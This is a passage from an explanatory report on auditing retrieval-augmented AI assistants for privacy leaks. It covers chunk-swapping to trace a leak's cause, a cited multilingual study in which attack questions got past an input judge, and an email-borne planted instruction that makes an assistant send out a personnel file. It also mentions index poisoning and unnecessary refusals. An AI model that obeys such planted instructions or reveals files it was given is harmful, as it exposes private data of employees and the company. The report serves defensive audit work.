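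Both rates apply only to the tested model with the instructions and settings used in the test. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on the Enron emails, the same attack triggered copying for 88.5% of questions with Gemini-3-flash and 0.5% with Qwen-3-235B, even though the search covered about as many chunks with both. A company that switched from Qwen to Gemini could turn a nearly harmless attack into a serious one without changing any documents or permissions. It should repeat the tests before it installs a new model. If a provider updates the model remotely, the company needs a way to stay on the tested version until it has tested the new one.

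### Finding the fault by swapping parts

After a leak, the auditor can use fixed contexts to find its cause. Suppose the assistant tells a sales employee that the company will cut four sales posts in the north in June. The company has recorded the ten chunks in the context, one of which came from the personnel file.

The auditor makes a clean set by replacing that chunk with the next-best one the employee may read, as a correct search would have done. The auditor then gives both sets to the deployed model and to a reference model, another model whose behaviour under these tests is already known. With 100 runs of each combination and the same question and instructions throughout, the results might be:

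| Retrieved chunks | Leaks by deployed model | Leaks by reference model |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded, with the personnel chunk | 64 of 100 | 9 of 100 |
| Clean | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Replacing the chunk stopped the leak in both models, so the plan almost certainly came from the personnel file. The employee had no right to read that file, so this is a retrieval failure. The deployed model is a much weaker second barrier than the reference model, but changing the model would hide the broken filter without fixing it.

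If both models leaked with the clean set, the plan would probably be in the remaining chunks. One might be the director's summary from the open folder, or the models might make the deduction about the northern office by combining several harmless chunks. If only the deployed model leaked with the clean set, it might have learned the plan in training, for example if the company had fine-tuned it on old personnel files. If no combination leaked, the record might be incomplete or the failure might be rare. A leak rate of about 3% could still produce no leaks in 100 runs.

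The auditor would interpret the same four numbers differently if the human resources manager had asked for a note that named nobody. The manager was entitled to the personnel chunk, so its presence would not be a fault. The difference between 64 and 9 would instead suggest that the deployed model follows the rule badly. The swap shows what the leak depends on, but the auditor still needs the company's access permissions to determine which part broke a rule.

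*Needle-in-RAG* (2026) uses a similar method to find the words responsible for a wrong answer. Its system logs everything during the original request, then masks the suspicious words or drops the whole chunk, and runs the model again to check whether the answer changes. Masking a few words disturbs the rest of the context less than removing a chunk.

Removing one chunk at a time can still mislead the auditor. If two chunks reveal the plan only in combination, removing either one stops the leak, so each seems to be the sole cause. If each chunk contains the whole plan, removing only one does not stop it, so neither seems to be a cause. The auditor should therefore also try removing suspicious chunks together.

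### An audit stage by stage

In *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) audited a complete pipeline and recorded the result at each stage. They wrote 100 English documents, such as work emails and medical notes, and put one invented personal detail in each. The attacker knew something harmless about a document, such as a project name, and used it to ask for the personal detail. They worded each request three ways in each of five languages, for a total of 1,500 trials.

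The system had two protections. An input judge, a language model, blocked or allowed each question. An output filter checked each answer for patterns typical of email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identifiers. Li and colleagues recorded whether the judge blocked the question, whether the search found the document, whether the answer contained the detail and whether the output filter caught it.

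In all five languages, the filter stopped every leak of the details it was designed for, which follow a set pattern. The results were very different for names and addresses, which have no such pattern. The table covers 40 documents per language and counts a document as leaked if any of the three wordings revealed its detail.

| Language of question | Leaked with output filter only | Leaked with both protections | Questions blocked by judge |
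|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Chinese | 62.5% | 0% | 97.7% |
| German | 77.5% | 0% | 96.0% |
| Arabic | 75.0% | 7.5% | 96.3% |
| Swahili | 42.5% | 17.5% | 76.7% |

Swahili questions leaked the least before Li and colleagues added the judge and the most afterwards, so the weak point for Swahili was the judge. In the stage records for the four languages other than English, the search found the right document less often than in English, by 16 to 29 percentage points, and the model repeated the private detail less often too. A test of only the finished system would have shown that Swahili was the worst case, and the cause might have seemed to be the model repeating private details more readily in that language.

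The judge blocked 76.7% of Swahili questions, but this average also understates the problem because an attacker needs only one wording that works. Of the 17 documents that leaked with the output filter alone, the judge allowed at least one leaking question for seven (41%).

Li and colleagues suspect that translation had obscured the purpose of some questions. The judge received only the question and did not block it, while the answering model also had the document and could infer the attacker's aim. To test this, they took 17 questions that had got past another version of the judge and caused leaks, and gave that judge the relevant document with each question. It then blocked 15. A judge from another developer, Mistral, blocked 1,498 of the 1,500 original questions without any document.

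The researchers tested no harmless questions, so a judge that blocked everything would have scored 1,500 out of 1,500. A company can't tell from these numbers whether either change would leave it with a usable assistant. Li and colleagues therefore present the 15 out of 17 as a clue to the cause, not as a defence ready for use.

The zeros in the table need the same caution, because zero leaks from 40 documents is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 6.3% by Li and colleagues' method and 7.2% by the exact formula. The languages are also hard to compare, because one small model family, Qwen2.5, translated the questions, judged them and wrote the answers. Its translations changed the project name or other identifier in 27–30% of cases, which made the documents harder to find. Native speakers would probably write better questions and might extract more from the system.

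The audit did not check permissions because anyone who could use the system could search every document. It is a good model for a company recording each stage, but the company would need to add a column for whether the user was allowed to see the document.

### Two audits that give false assurance

Suppose a company's permission filter is broken, and the search returns a personnel file to anyone who asks about the sales team. An auditor tests only the model, putting the file in the context 300 times and asking about redundancies as a sales employee would. The model refuses every time, and the company wrongly concludes that the file is safe. If staff ask 5,000 such questions a year, the test result is compatible with up to 50 leaks, even without an attacker. The assistant may also reveal the file's name by listing it among its sources. If the company connects a second assistant with a different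 model to the same index, the 300 refusals are not evidence of how that model will behave.

The refusals make the broken filter harder to notice, because employees see a polite answer and have no reason to report anything. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a survey, argues that the model can't reliably compensate for false or missing documents unless the company also monitors retrieval and how the system builds the context.

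The opposite mistake is to test only permissions. Suppose an auditor compares the retrieval filter with the source permissions and finds no violation. The next day, an outsider's email makes the human resources manager's AI assistant send out the personnel file. Repeating the comparison would still show no violation, because the manager is allowed to read both the email and the file.

A fixed-context test with a planted instruction could have revealed the model's weakness. To test the whole pipeline, an auditor could have sent a harmless instruction to a test mailbox, asked the assistant for a summary, and recorded every connection to an outside server. This would also have revealed outgoing routes that a test of the model alone can't reach, such as a background service that opens links.

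The table matches each kind of failure to a test. The company sets the limits in the pass criteria before testing, based on how many requests it expects and how much harm one failure would do.

| Failure | Test | Evidence | Pass criterion | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised retrieval | Compare what each user retrieves with that user's rights in the source system | Record of every chunk in the context | No chunk from outside A(u) on any path | A secret file that the source system itself wrongly opens to everyone |
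| Index poisoning | Compare the index with its approved sources, then give the model a false passage with and without a contradicting one | Hashes, author records and answers from repeated runs | Every chunk matches its source, and the upper bound on repeated falsehoods is below the limit | A falsehood from an approved author that no other document contradicts |
| Boundary circumvention | Have the assistant summarise and save a marked document, then search for the mark from an account without access | Contents of summaries, graphs, caches, logs and backups | The mark appears only where its permitted readers can reach it | Routes nobody listed, and copies that leave out the mark |
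| Model failure | Give the model a secret or a planted instruction, with many wordings and several turns | Counts of leaks, obeyed instructions and unnecessary refusals | The upper bound on failures and the rate of unnecessary refusals are both below their limits | Attackers better than the one in the test, and forbidden files that the search releases |
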